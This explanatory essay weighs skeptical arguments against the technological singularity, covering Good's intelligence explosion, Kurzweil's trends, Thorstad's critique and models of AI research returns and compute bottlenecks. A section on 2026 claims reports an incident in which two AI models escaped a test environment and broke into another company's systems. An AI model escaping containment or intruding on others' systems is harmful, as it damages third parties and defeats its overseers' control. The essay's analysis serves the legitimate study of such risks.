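# Three skeptical arguments against the technological singularity: no evidence, recency bias and economic breakdown

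## What is the singularity, and what do the three objections claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for humans to predict or steer. The usual proposal is that it would begin with an intelligence explosion, in which machines design successively better machines at a rising pace. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, would drive the explosion. It would amount to an explosion only if it kept speeding up. It could instead run at a steady rate for decades, or fade as further improvements became harder to find.

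Skeptics have raised many objections to the singularity, including three that address different parts of the idea. The first is that the singularity is a hunch without evidence. The second is that people who see history speeding up give too much weight to recent events. The third is that very capable machines would wreck the economy that pays for them before a singularity could start. The strength of each objection depends on which singularity the skeptic means, because the word has referred to at least three separate claims since the 1950s.

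### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In *John von Neumann*, a memoir published the year after the mathematician's death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam gave the subject one sentence, which he did not present as von Neumann's exact words. He proposed no mechanism and did not mention machine intelligence.

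The mechanism has a separate history, which Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, traces to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and to a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966) gave the classic statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965. He opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent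 machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Good's claim rests on a feedback loop, not on any trend in the history of technology. The loop requires a first machine of the right kind, and each gain in ability must be large enough to produce the next. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since a new round requires only training new models, and Forethought expects it to be the first to run without people. Chip production would probably come last, because new factories take a long time to build. An explosion might run on software alone, on software and chip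 technology, or on all three.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) applied the word "singularity" to Good's machine but drew a different conclusion from it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium. His singularity is a limit to prediction, a point "where our models must be discarded". He compared the change to the rise of humans among animals. Natural selection tests solutions in the world over generations, while people can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests even faster would outpace human foresight in the same way. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel this limit, as "an opaque wall across the future".

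Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. He thought this intelligence might come from AI, but also from large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain. He based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If the singularity were not going to happen, he expected that hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed to continue the trend.

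The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the singularity into the continuation of a trend. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that every evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the methods it has gained at one stage to create the next, and therefore speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which adds a second layer of growth. Any single method runs out in the end. A paradigm shift, a change to a new basic method, then carries the growth on, as when transistors took over from vacuum tubes. (In his charts of history the paradigm shifts are milestones such as writing, printing and the computer.)

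Kurzweil estimated that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end gives a similar figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. The total depends on the doubling continuing, and the last decade alone supplies about half of it.

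In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected growth to look almost vertical before the middle of the century. He expected people to merge with their technology, whereas Good had expected machines to leave people behind. He also rejected Vinge's wall, because he thought people could already think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

Yudkowsky (2007), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these positions into three schools, which he called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, matches them to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. The schools share a vocabulary, but one can be right while another is wrong. Good could be right about the loop even if technology had advanced at a constant pace until the first ultraintelligent machine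 appeared. Kurzweil's curve could also continue through many human inventions without an intelligence explosion. A strong version of the trend claim, which says that smooth curves let people forecast technology with some precision, is hard to reconcile with Vinge's claim that forecasting must fail.

### Three shapes of growth

The dispute is partly about which growth curve technology follows. In exponential growth, a quantity increases by the same percentage in every period, so each doubling takes equally long. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, fast enough for the formula to reach infinity at a finite date. S-shaped growth looks exponential at first, then slows as the quantity nears a ceiling.

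The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially grow at 10 per cent a year. The yearly rate of change of a quantity *x* is 0.1*x* for the exponential case, 0.1*x*² for the hyperbolic case and (*x*/9)(1 − *x*/10) for the S-shaped case, which has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.3 |
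| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | no finite value | 2.5 |
| 20 | 7.4 | – | 5.1 |
| 50 | 148 | – | 9.7 |

The hyperbolic quantity equals 10/(10 − *t*) after *t* years. It takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. These times add up to 10 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a decade. In year 10 the formula divides by zero, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The exponential quantity doubles every 6.9 years and is finite at every date, while the S-shaped one never passes 10.

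Doubling times can keep shrinking without growth becoming infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Under such growth, the later doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. Kurzweil accepted this. In his account, growth rates stay finite, and the break in history exists only from the standpoint of unenhanced humans.

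The computer scientist Ed Felten saw no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre. He wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment under the post, pointing out that human population growth had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and eventually 1 per cent. Christiano granted that growth rates cannot rise for ever. He thought the useful question was whether growth could still reach 10 or 100 per cent a year, which most people would count as a singularity.

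Christiano's question seems the better one. A formula that gives infinity for a physical quantity must break down before the date when it does so, so one can defend the singularity without defending a literal infinity. Very fast growth would suffice if it lasted long enough. The table also shows why extrapolation is risky. In year 5 the exponential and S-shaped quantities differ by less than 2 per cent, and real measurements are seldom clean enough to separate two curves that close.

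### What each objection would prove

In 2008, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker gave a well-known version of the no-evidence objection: being able to imagine a future does not make it likely, or even possible. If the objection is sound, it removes a reason to expect a singularity but does not prove that one cannot happen. Missing evidence counts against an event only if the event's approach should have left traces by now. Vinge's description of failure is therefore useful, because it gives observers something to look for. New measurements may also supply the evidence that Pinker found lacking, so this objection could be overturned in a way that a proof of impossibility could not.

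The recency objection is narrower. People remember and record more of the recent past than of the distant past, so lists of great milestones may crowd towards the present even if important changes have always come at the same rate. If so, charts of ever-closer paradigm shifts and the common feeling of living in unusually fast times are poor evidence of acceleration. The objection would not discredit Kurzweil's plot of the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers, which depends much less on judgments about which events were historic, or Good's argument, which contains no timeline. Kurzweil held that recent experience causes the opposite mistake, because people's memories are dominated by the latest pace of change, so they project that pace forward and underestimate what is coming. The same person could make both mistakes, exaggerating past acceleration while assuming that future change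 will continue at the current pace.

The economic objection concerns an obstacle to the singularity rather than the evidence for it. Martin Ford, a writer on automation, calls his version the technology paradox. He argues that machines far short of a singularity could do most routine jobs, and that the loss of wages would remove the consumer demand that pays for better machines. If he is right, there would be no singularity even if Good was right about the loop. This is the strongest conclusion of the three objections, but it also needs the most premises. The jobs must disappear before the loop takes hold, other spending must not replace what workers used to spend, and the investors behind AI must depend on those workers as customers.

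Vinge foresaw the same unemployment but took it as a sign that the singularity was approaching, listing the automation of higher and higher-level jobs among its symptoms. He also thought each advance would bring such compelling economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Ford and Vinge can therefore agree about how good the machines will become but disagree about whether anyone would still have the money and the motive to improve them.

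This also separates the economic objection from the other two. Ford's argument requires rapid progress in AI, at least up to the point of mass automation, whereas Pinker and those who suspect recency bias question the grounds for expecting acceleration. A skeptic can hold all three views consistently only by making the economic one conditional, arguing that there is no good reason to expect AI progress to accelerate, but that if it did, the economy would fail before a singularity. Evidence will rarely support all three views at once. Strong results in AI make Ford's starting point more plausible but weaken the claim that the singularity is only a hunch, and a long stall would do the reverse.

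## Is the singularity more than a hunch?

Steven Pinker wrote in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He recalled that the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars imagined in his childhood never arrived, and added that processing power would not magically solve every problem. The failed predictions are a fair warning against any forecast that rests only on a vivid picture, but they do not refute a forecast supported by an argument. His remark about processing power counters the argument that faster computers will lead to smarter machines, though not Good's argument that machines will improve because they take over their own design.

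In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, the essayist Freddie deBoer writes that the prediction of an AI takeover depends on a sudden development that makes self-improvement possible, leads to superintelligence, gives the systems their own intentions and turns those intentions against humanity. He says nobody has adequate evidence for any of these steps. Only self-improvement and superintelligence matter to whether a singularity will happen, since the other two steps concern whether it would be a disaster. DeBoer also complains that nobody has defined the event well enough to say which observation would show that it had begun, so no prediction of it can be proved wrong.

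El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues almost the opposite, that the idea has been tested against the evidence and failed. He finds no case of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good wrote. Experiments that attempted it produced small gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and human researchers conceived every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025.

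DeBoer and El Louadi cannot both be right about the same claim, because if no observation could count against the singularity, sixty years of observations cannot either. They probably mean different things by "the singularity". A vague break in history is hard to test, as deBoer says, but Good's loop is a definite prediction about how capable machines will affect the pace of AI research.

El Louadi's charts are weaker than his observation. One shows the prediction error of AI models falling smoothly since 2012, with no break that would suggest self-improvement. However, he did not measure these errors but calculated them from the growth in computing power used for training, using a published formula, so the curve would be smooth whatever had happened in the laboratories. Another chart compares rising research spending, from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with shrinking gains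 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as models approach full marks.

### The argument as a set of premises

I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. By his definition, such a machine would be better than people at designing machines, but it does not follow that anyone will build one or that each improvement will be large enough to keep the process going.

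The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill the gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued in stages, from human-level machines to machines more intelligent than any person, and then to machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each stage would follow, he argued, unless something intervened, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The steps between stages rely on his proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion.

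Put together, the case from Good and Chalmers needs five premises.

| Premise | Kind | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| People will build a machine that designs AI at least as well as they do | Empirical | What AI systems can do |
| A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities surpasses them at designing machines | Conceptual | Good's definition |
| Much better designs are possible | Empirical | Limits of software, hardware and physics |
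| Each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in design ability | Empirical | Returns to research effort |
| The cycle repeats many times and quickly | Empirical | Time and resources that each round takes |

The proportionality thesis matters most. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If every later generation also improves by 10 per cent, fifty generations multiply intelligence by about 117. If each gain is instead half the size of the previous one (10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on), the total increase stays below 22 per cent however many generations follow. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, as Good expected, but only the constant 10 per cent gains produce an explosion.

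The singularity is more than something people imagine, because there is an argument for it. One of the argument's premises is true by definition, and the other four need data. Pinker's charge fails against the argument's form but could still succeed against those four premises, which is where the most careful philosophical skeptic has focused.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to the human level. He rejects the hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving machines will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

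At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years it would still take twenty. Most advocates have therefore assumed hyperbolic growth. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population, which fitted the past well and gave an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

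Thorstad's general objection is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, meaning that a claim with a low initial probability needs strong support before anyone should believe it. He gives four specific reasons for thinking the growth is so unlikely.

He expects research on AI to get harder as it goes on. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. Better anglers do not change this, because the remaining fish are still harder to catch than the first ones were. Machines might avoid some human difficulties, such as mastering an ever-larger body of knowledge, but they would still run out of easy discoveries. Even a slight decline in research productivity would compound into a very large one over many cycles.

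He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Self-improvement would need mines, factories and power supplies as well as faster software, and a delay in any one could hold back the rest. Chip designers also face physical limits. They already struggle to remove heat from circuits and to work with transistors only about ten atoms wide, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

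Thorstad's remaining doubt is whether intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be about 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

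The doubts about harder research, bottlenecks and physical limits show that growth must slow at some point, but not where. Change could become too fast to predict or steer long before then. Even if research could speed up only tenfold, as in Thorstad's example, a decade of progress could still happen in a year. His argument is much stronger against Bostrom's 18-month curve than against a shorter burst.

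The argument from performance depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially, and neither measure is the true scale of intelligence.

Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that does rise exponentially, and says they have not provided a plausible one. Some of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) pointed to a candidate that appeared after his paper, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete, as measured by the nonprofit METR. Its exponential rise weakens his claim that no such measure exists, although the length of a task is not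 obviously a measure of intelligence either.

### What Chalmers and Bostrom offered as data

Chalmers gave little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He suggested that a 10 per cent increase in capacity would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent, and pointed out that a small advantage in design ability had let Alan Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that large early gains could be followed by small ones. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet could not have done his work. Both objections seem right. The argument for a singularity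 requires the thesis to hold repeatedly, and the Turing example shows only that it could hold somewhere.

Bostrom offered more detail. He wrote the rate at which intelligence changes as a fraction:

rate of change = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the machine supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence *I*. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, because the rate of change is proportional to *I*, and hyperbolically if recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, because the rate is then proportional to *I*².

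The argument then depends on whether recalcitrance would fall. Bostrom imagined that engineers might simplify an emulated human brain, feed a system much more text or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these could all bring improvements, perhaps quickly, but sees no reason to expect them to continue for long enough. Bostrom also imagined that one clever software insight, or a shift to more general reasoning, could cause a sudden burst of progress. Thorstad replies that Bostrom is restating the hope for such a burst without supporting it.

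The dispute over history is harder to settle. Bostrom supposed that a system had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, broadly in line with past progress in hardware and software. Recalcitrance would then have fallen in inverse proportion to capacity, as his hyperbolic model requires. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant, since doubling hardware capacity took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

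That conclusion does not follow for hardware. The eighteenfold rise is in effort per *doubling*, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per *unit*. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so a doubling at the end of the period added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start, for eighteen times the effort. The effort per added transistor therefore fell enormously. Thorstad's other point, that a count of transistors does not measure intelligence, is sound, but it leaves recalcitrance unknown rather than high.

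### The retreat to a weaker hypothesis

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought answer Thorstad and other skeptics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. In their description, the hypothesis is that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They distinguish a strong version, which keeps the demanding assumptions about growth, from a weak version, which requires only that progress be rapid for a time. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it, faces weaker objections, and should worry people who work on AI safety nearly as much as the strong one.

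For the strong version, they use data on machine learning progress and a mathematical model of when research by machines would speed up. The model requires estimates of the returns to research. In it, doubling the computing power available to AI researchers, adjusted for better software, doubles the amount of research they do. A critic of the draft objected that running five copies of a system is not like hiring five people, because the copies share the same training and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies could work on different tasks and retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring people must eventually accept weaker candidates. Neither had measurements of how much an extra copy adds when many are already running.

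Anyone who falls back on the weak version gives up Bostrom's curve and the claim that growth must keep accelerating, so Thorstad succeeds against the view he chose to challenge. But this concession matters less than it seems to, because a singularity, in the sense of change that people cannot steer, depends on how fast institutions respond as well as on how fast machines improve. A two-year burst could end before governments had acted.

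Thorstad anticipated some of this when he argued that if powerful machines emerge more slowly, rival projects have more time to compete and society has more time to learn, so anyone who predicts disaster must work harder to explain how the machines would gain control. Whether the weak version is "nearly as worrisome" therefore depends on how large the burst is and how long it lasts, which the label "weak" doesn't specify.

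### Burden of proof and missing evidence

Thorstad places the burden of proof on advocates, which is reasonable when they say, as Good does, that the explosion will unquestionably follow. But people who confidently deny it bear the same burden. Near the start of his paper, Thorstad writes that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but his arguments support the more modest conclusion he reaches later, that nobody should place *substantial confidence* in it. If one side fails to meet its burden of proof, a person is left with the probability they started with.

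It therefore matters how low that starting point should be, and this is not clear from the history of technology. Sustained exponential growth is rare, but Thorstad's own figures show that transistor counts grew exponentially for fifty years, over more than seven orders of magnitude. The growth he finds extraordinary has therefore happened in a quantity close to intelligence, though intelligence itself has no agreed measure in which such growth could be shown.

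El Louadi goes further and argues that sixty years without evidence should lower belief in a coming catastrophe. He is replying to advocates, who often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He is right that absence can count as evidence, as long as the hypothesis gave people reason to expect some by now.

The size of the change depends on what the hypothesis predicted and by what date. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Suppose a reader in 1966 had given this a probability of 55 per cent, with 35 per cent for a later date and 10 per cent for never. When the century ended without such a machine, the reader should have raised "never" to about 22 per cent and "later" to about 78. The failed prediction is evidence against Good's skill as a forecaster and moderate evidence that no one will ever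 build the machine, but on these assumptions someone probably still will.

The absence of an explosion so far is hardly any evidence against the loop. Good predicted an explosion *after* machines became better designers than people. Until then, people who believe in the loop and people who reject it both expect human researchers to make the advances. Most of El Louadi's sixty years therefore do not test the loop, just as a pile of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction does not test whether a larger pile would. His argument gains force as machines take on more of the research. Anthropic has reported that its model Claude does a growing share of the work on its successors. If such shares kept rising for years with no effect on the pace of progress, the absence of an explosion would become real evidence against one.

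### What expert opinion adds

Without a decisive test, people often ask experts. In 2017 Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. It asked how likely they thought it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Twenty-nine per cent thought it likely or quite likely, 21 per cent gave it about an even chance, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The survey predates the first large language models, so it is best read as a record of what the field thought when the question was still remote.

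Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine at universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, such as limited computing power or data, so at least eleven of the 25 must have both named the risk and expressed such doubts. These researchers took self-improvement seriously without being sure of an explosion, a position that resembles Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's weak hypothesis.

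The interviews cannot show how common this view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. They found some of the people they invited by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through workshops on related subjects or recommendations from earlier participants. They tried to include contrarians and do not claim to have found a consensus.

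The split between company researchers and academics is more telling. Most researchers at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected it to require new ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good research ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for machines. A PhD student pointed out that even experts cannot reliably recognize a groundbreaking idea in advance, which would make it hard to train a model to do so.

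Company researchers said that they had seen one skeptical argument after another turn out to be false. Some academics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors. One also admitted that raising the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Believers in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies. The split could mean that company researchers know something that outsiders do not, or that each workplace attracts and rewards people who share its prevailing view. Interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations, so expert opinion shows that the question is serious but does little to answer it.

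### Claims that the singularity has begun

In 2026 several heads of technology companies said that the singularity had arrived. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a podcast that "we are now in the singularity", according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. Elon Musk had made the same claim on X earlier in the year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported.

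Altman's evidence was thin. He said that AI had been advancing along an exponential curve, with no single moment that marked the tipping point, and that what he and his colleagues had joked about at lunch ten years earlier was now happening. An exponential curve has the same doubling time throughout, so it gives no reason to date the singularity to 2026 instead of 2016 or 2036. He had already written that humanity was "past the event horizon" in a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. He also made testable predictions there, including AI systems with new scientific insights by 2026. If they come true, they will show that machines have become very capable, but they will not by themselves show that people can no longer predict or steer what follows.

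His supporters pointed to coding agents, record spending on computing and the pace of new models, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. The claim also felt more concrete because four days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI had reduced the models' safety refusals for the test and has since patched the flaws they used. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, called the incident a gross failure of security governance and saw no sign of an emerging superintelligence.

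The scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied that none of the executives had defined what they meant. He argued that, on the usual definition, the singularity has plainly not arrived, because people could still shut the systems down and mainly greed stops them. This is a good answer to the claim that the machines are already beyond control. It is less reassuring about whether people are steering events, since a power that nobody is willing to use does not change what happens. Marcus doubted that later generations would ever call a single moment the singularity, and ruled out such a moment this decade.

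Bostrom, whose model of an intelligence explosion Thorstad attacked, did not endorse Altman's claim either. He compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which a falling traveller can cross without noticing. If the comparison is right, nobody could refute Altman by pointing out that life feels normal, but Altman could not know that he was right either. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He said that using one of today's systems is like employing a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because the systems cannot keep learning from their work as a person does.

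## What would make self-improvement accelerate instead of fade?

Self-improvement speeds up if AI systems gain research ability faster than the research gets harder. Growth economists can write this as a condition on a single number, which people can try to measure. The number describes software efficiency, which doubles if a better algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. Chalmers's thesis that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence is harder to test, because intelligence has no agreed scale.

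### A condition on the returns to research

Let S stand for software efficiency and R for all the research that has ever gone into it, with both set to 1 at the start. Assume that

S = R^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency doubles r times. Assume also that machines do all the research, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that research per month rises in proportion to S, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers at work.

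For S to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it. The machines get through this research twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This factor is above 1 when r is below 1, and below 1 when r is above 1. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

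| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 16 months | 174 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 9.5 months | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |

At r = 0.7, progress never stops, but it soon becomes very slow. At r = 1, it is exponential. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.794 times as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, the formula reaches infinity after 12 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 58, months.

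Research gets harder in all three cases. Even at r = 1.5, each doubling needs 59 per cent more research than the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. Progress can therefore accelerate even in Thorstad's pond that is running out of easy fish, as long as the number of anglers grows faster than the fish become scarce. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity has also fallen in many fields outside AI, but a discovery in those fields does not double the number of people looking for the next one.

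The model's assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much research is optimistic. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from existing experiments that many agents working in parallel can solve a lot of problems quickly, but that on harder problems the benefit of adding agents shrinks fast and may disappear. He grants that there are fewer experiments than he would like. Suppose that doubling the number of copies raised useful research by only 41 per cent. In the r = 1.5 case, each doubling would still need 59 per cent more research, so it would take about 12 per cent longer than the last and the explosion would fade.

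### How short can a generation be?

The formula also treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain contributes immediately. In practice, an AI system must design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

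His theorem has two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit in before some date. The gains must add up to infinity, so that capability passes every finite level. There is a singularity in the mathematical sense if and only if both conditions hold.

If generations shorten too slowly, capability stays finite at every point in time, however much each generation adds. For example, if they take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, like the doublings in Kurzweil's "double" exponential growth, only finitely many fit into any finite stretch of time. If they instead take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into a single year, and capability passes every limit by the end of that year even if each generation adds only one unit.

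Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Chips double in speed every two years, and at some point AI takes over designing them. The next doubling takes two years. The AI designers then run twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, the next takes half a year, and so on, and the total time approaches four years. The model works only if no step in making a chip takes a fixed amount of time.

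Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it capable, so the gains from rewriting it would probably run out soon if nothing else changed.

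If no generation could take less than three months, the r = 1.5 curve would stop being realistic around month 47, well before month 58. Its seventh doubling ends then, after taking three months and bringing efficiency to 128 times its starting level, and every later doubling is shorter. Growth might still speed up, since one generation could bring several doublings, but it would stay finite. In Ord's model, this kind of growth, faster than exponential but without a singularity, is the normal result of strong feedback. He finds it plausible that an explosion would speed up while generations were getting shorter, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they could shrink no further, and finally level off.

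This makes an explosion harder to recognize from its early stages. If an AI system's capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, the simple formula would suggest a curve heading for infinity. Ord points out that if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 points, capability would still be finite at every date. A measured value of r has the same weakness, because it covers only the range that researchers have observed and r could change later. Ord counts a value above the threshold as evidence for an explosion, but limited evidence, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. (The exponent in his own equations equals 2 − 1/r, which passes 1 at the same point as r.)

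### Can thinking replace computing power?

An AI company needs chips both to run artificial researchers and to run their experiments. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many researchers on its chips, but it cannot necessarily test twice as many ideas. Whether this matters depends on how well thought can replace experiments. A good researcher may get by with fewer chips by choosing experiments more carefully or running them on a smaller scale, in which case labour and computing power are substitutes. They are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, for instance because ideas that work in small models must be retested in large ones.

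Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Inputs are called substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed amount of computing power, and researchers and computing power are equally important at the start. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as many researchers produce 1.8 times as much research, and a million times as many produce just under twice as much. At an elasticity of 2, the same increases in researchers multiply research by 4.3 and about 250,000.

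Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that r above 1 is enough for an explosion if labour and computing power are substitutes. If they are complements, a fixed stock of chips eventually holds research back no matter how many artificial researchers there are. An explosion would then require each percentage improvement in algorithms to become easier to find as algorithms get better. Under that assumption, even a constant team of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

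Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of computing from rental rates for AI chips.

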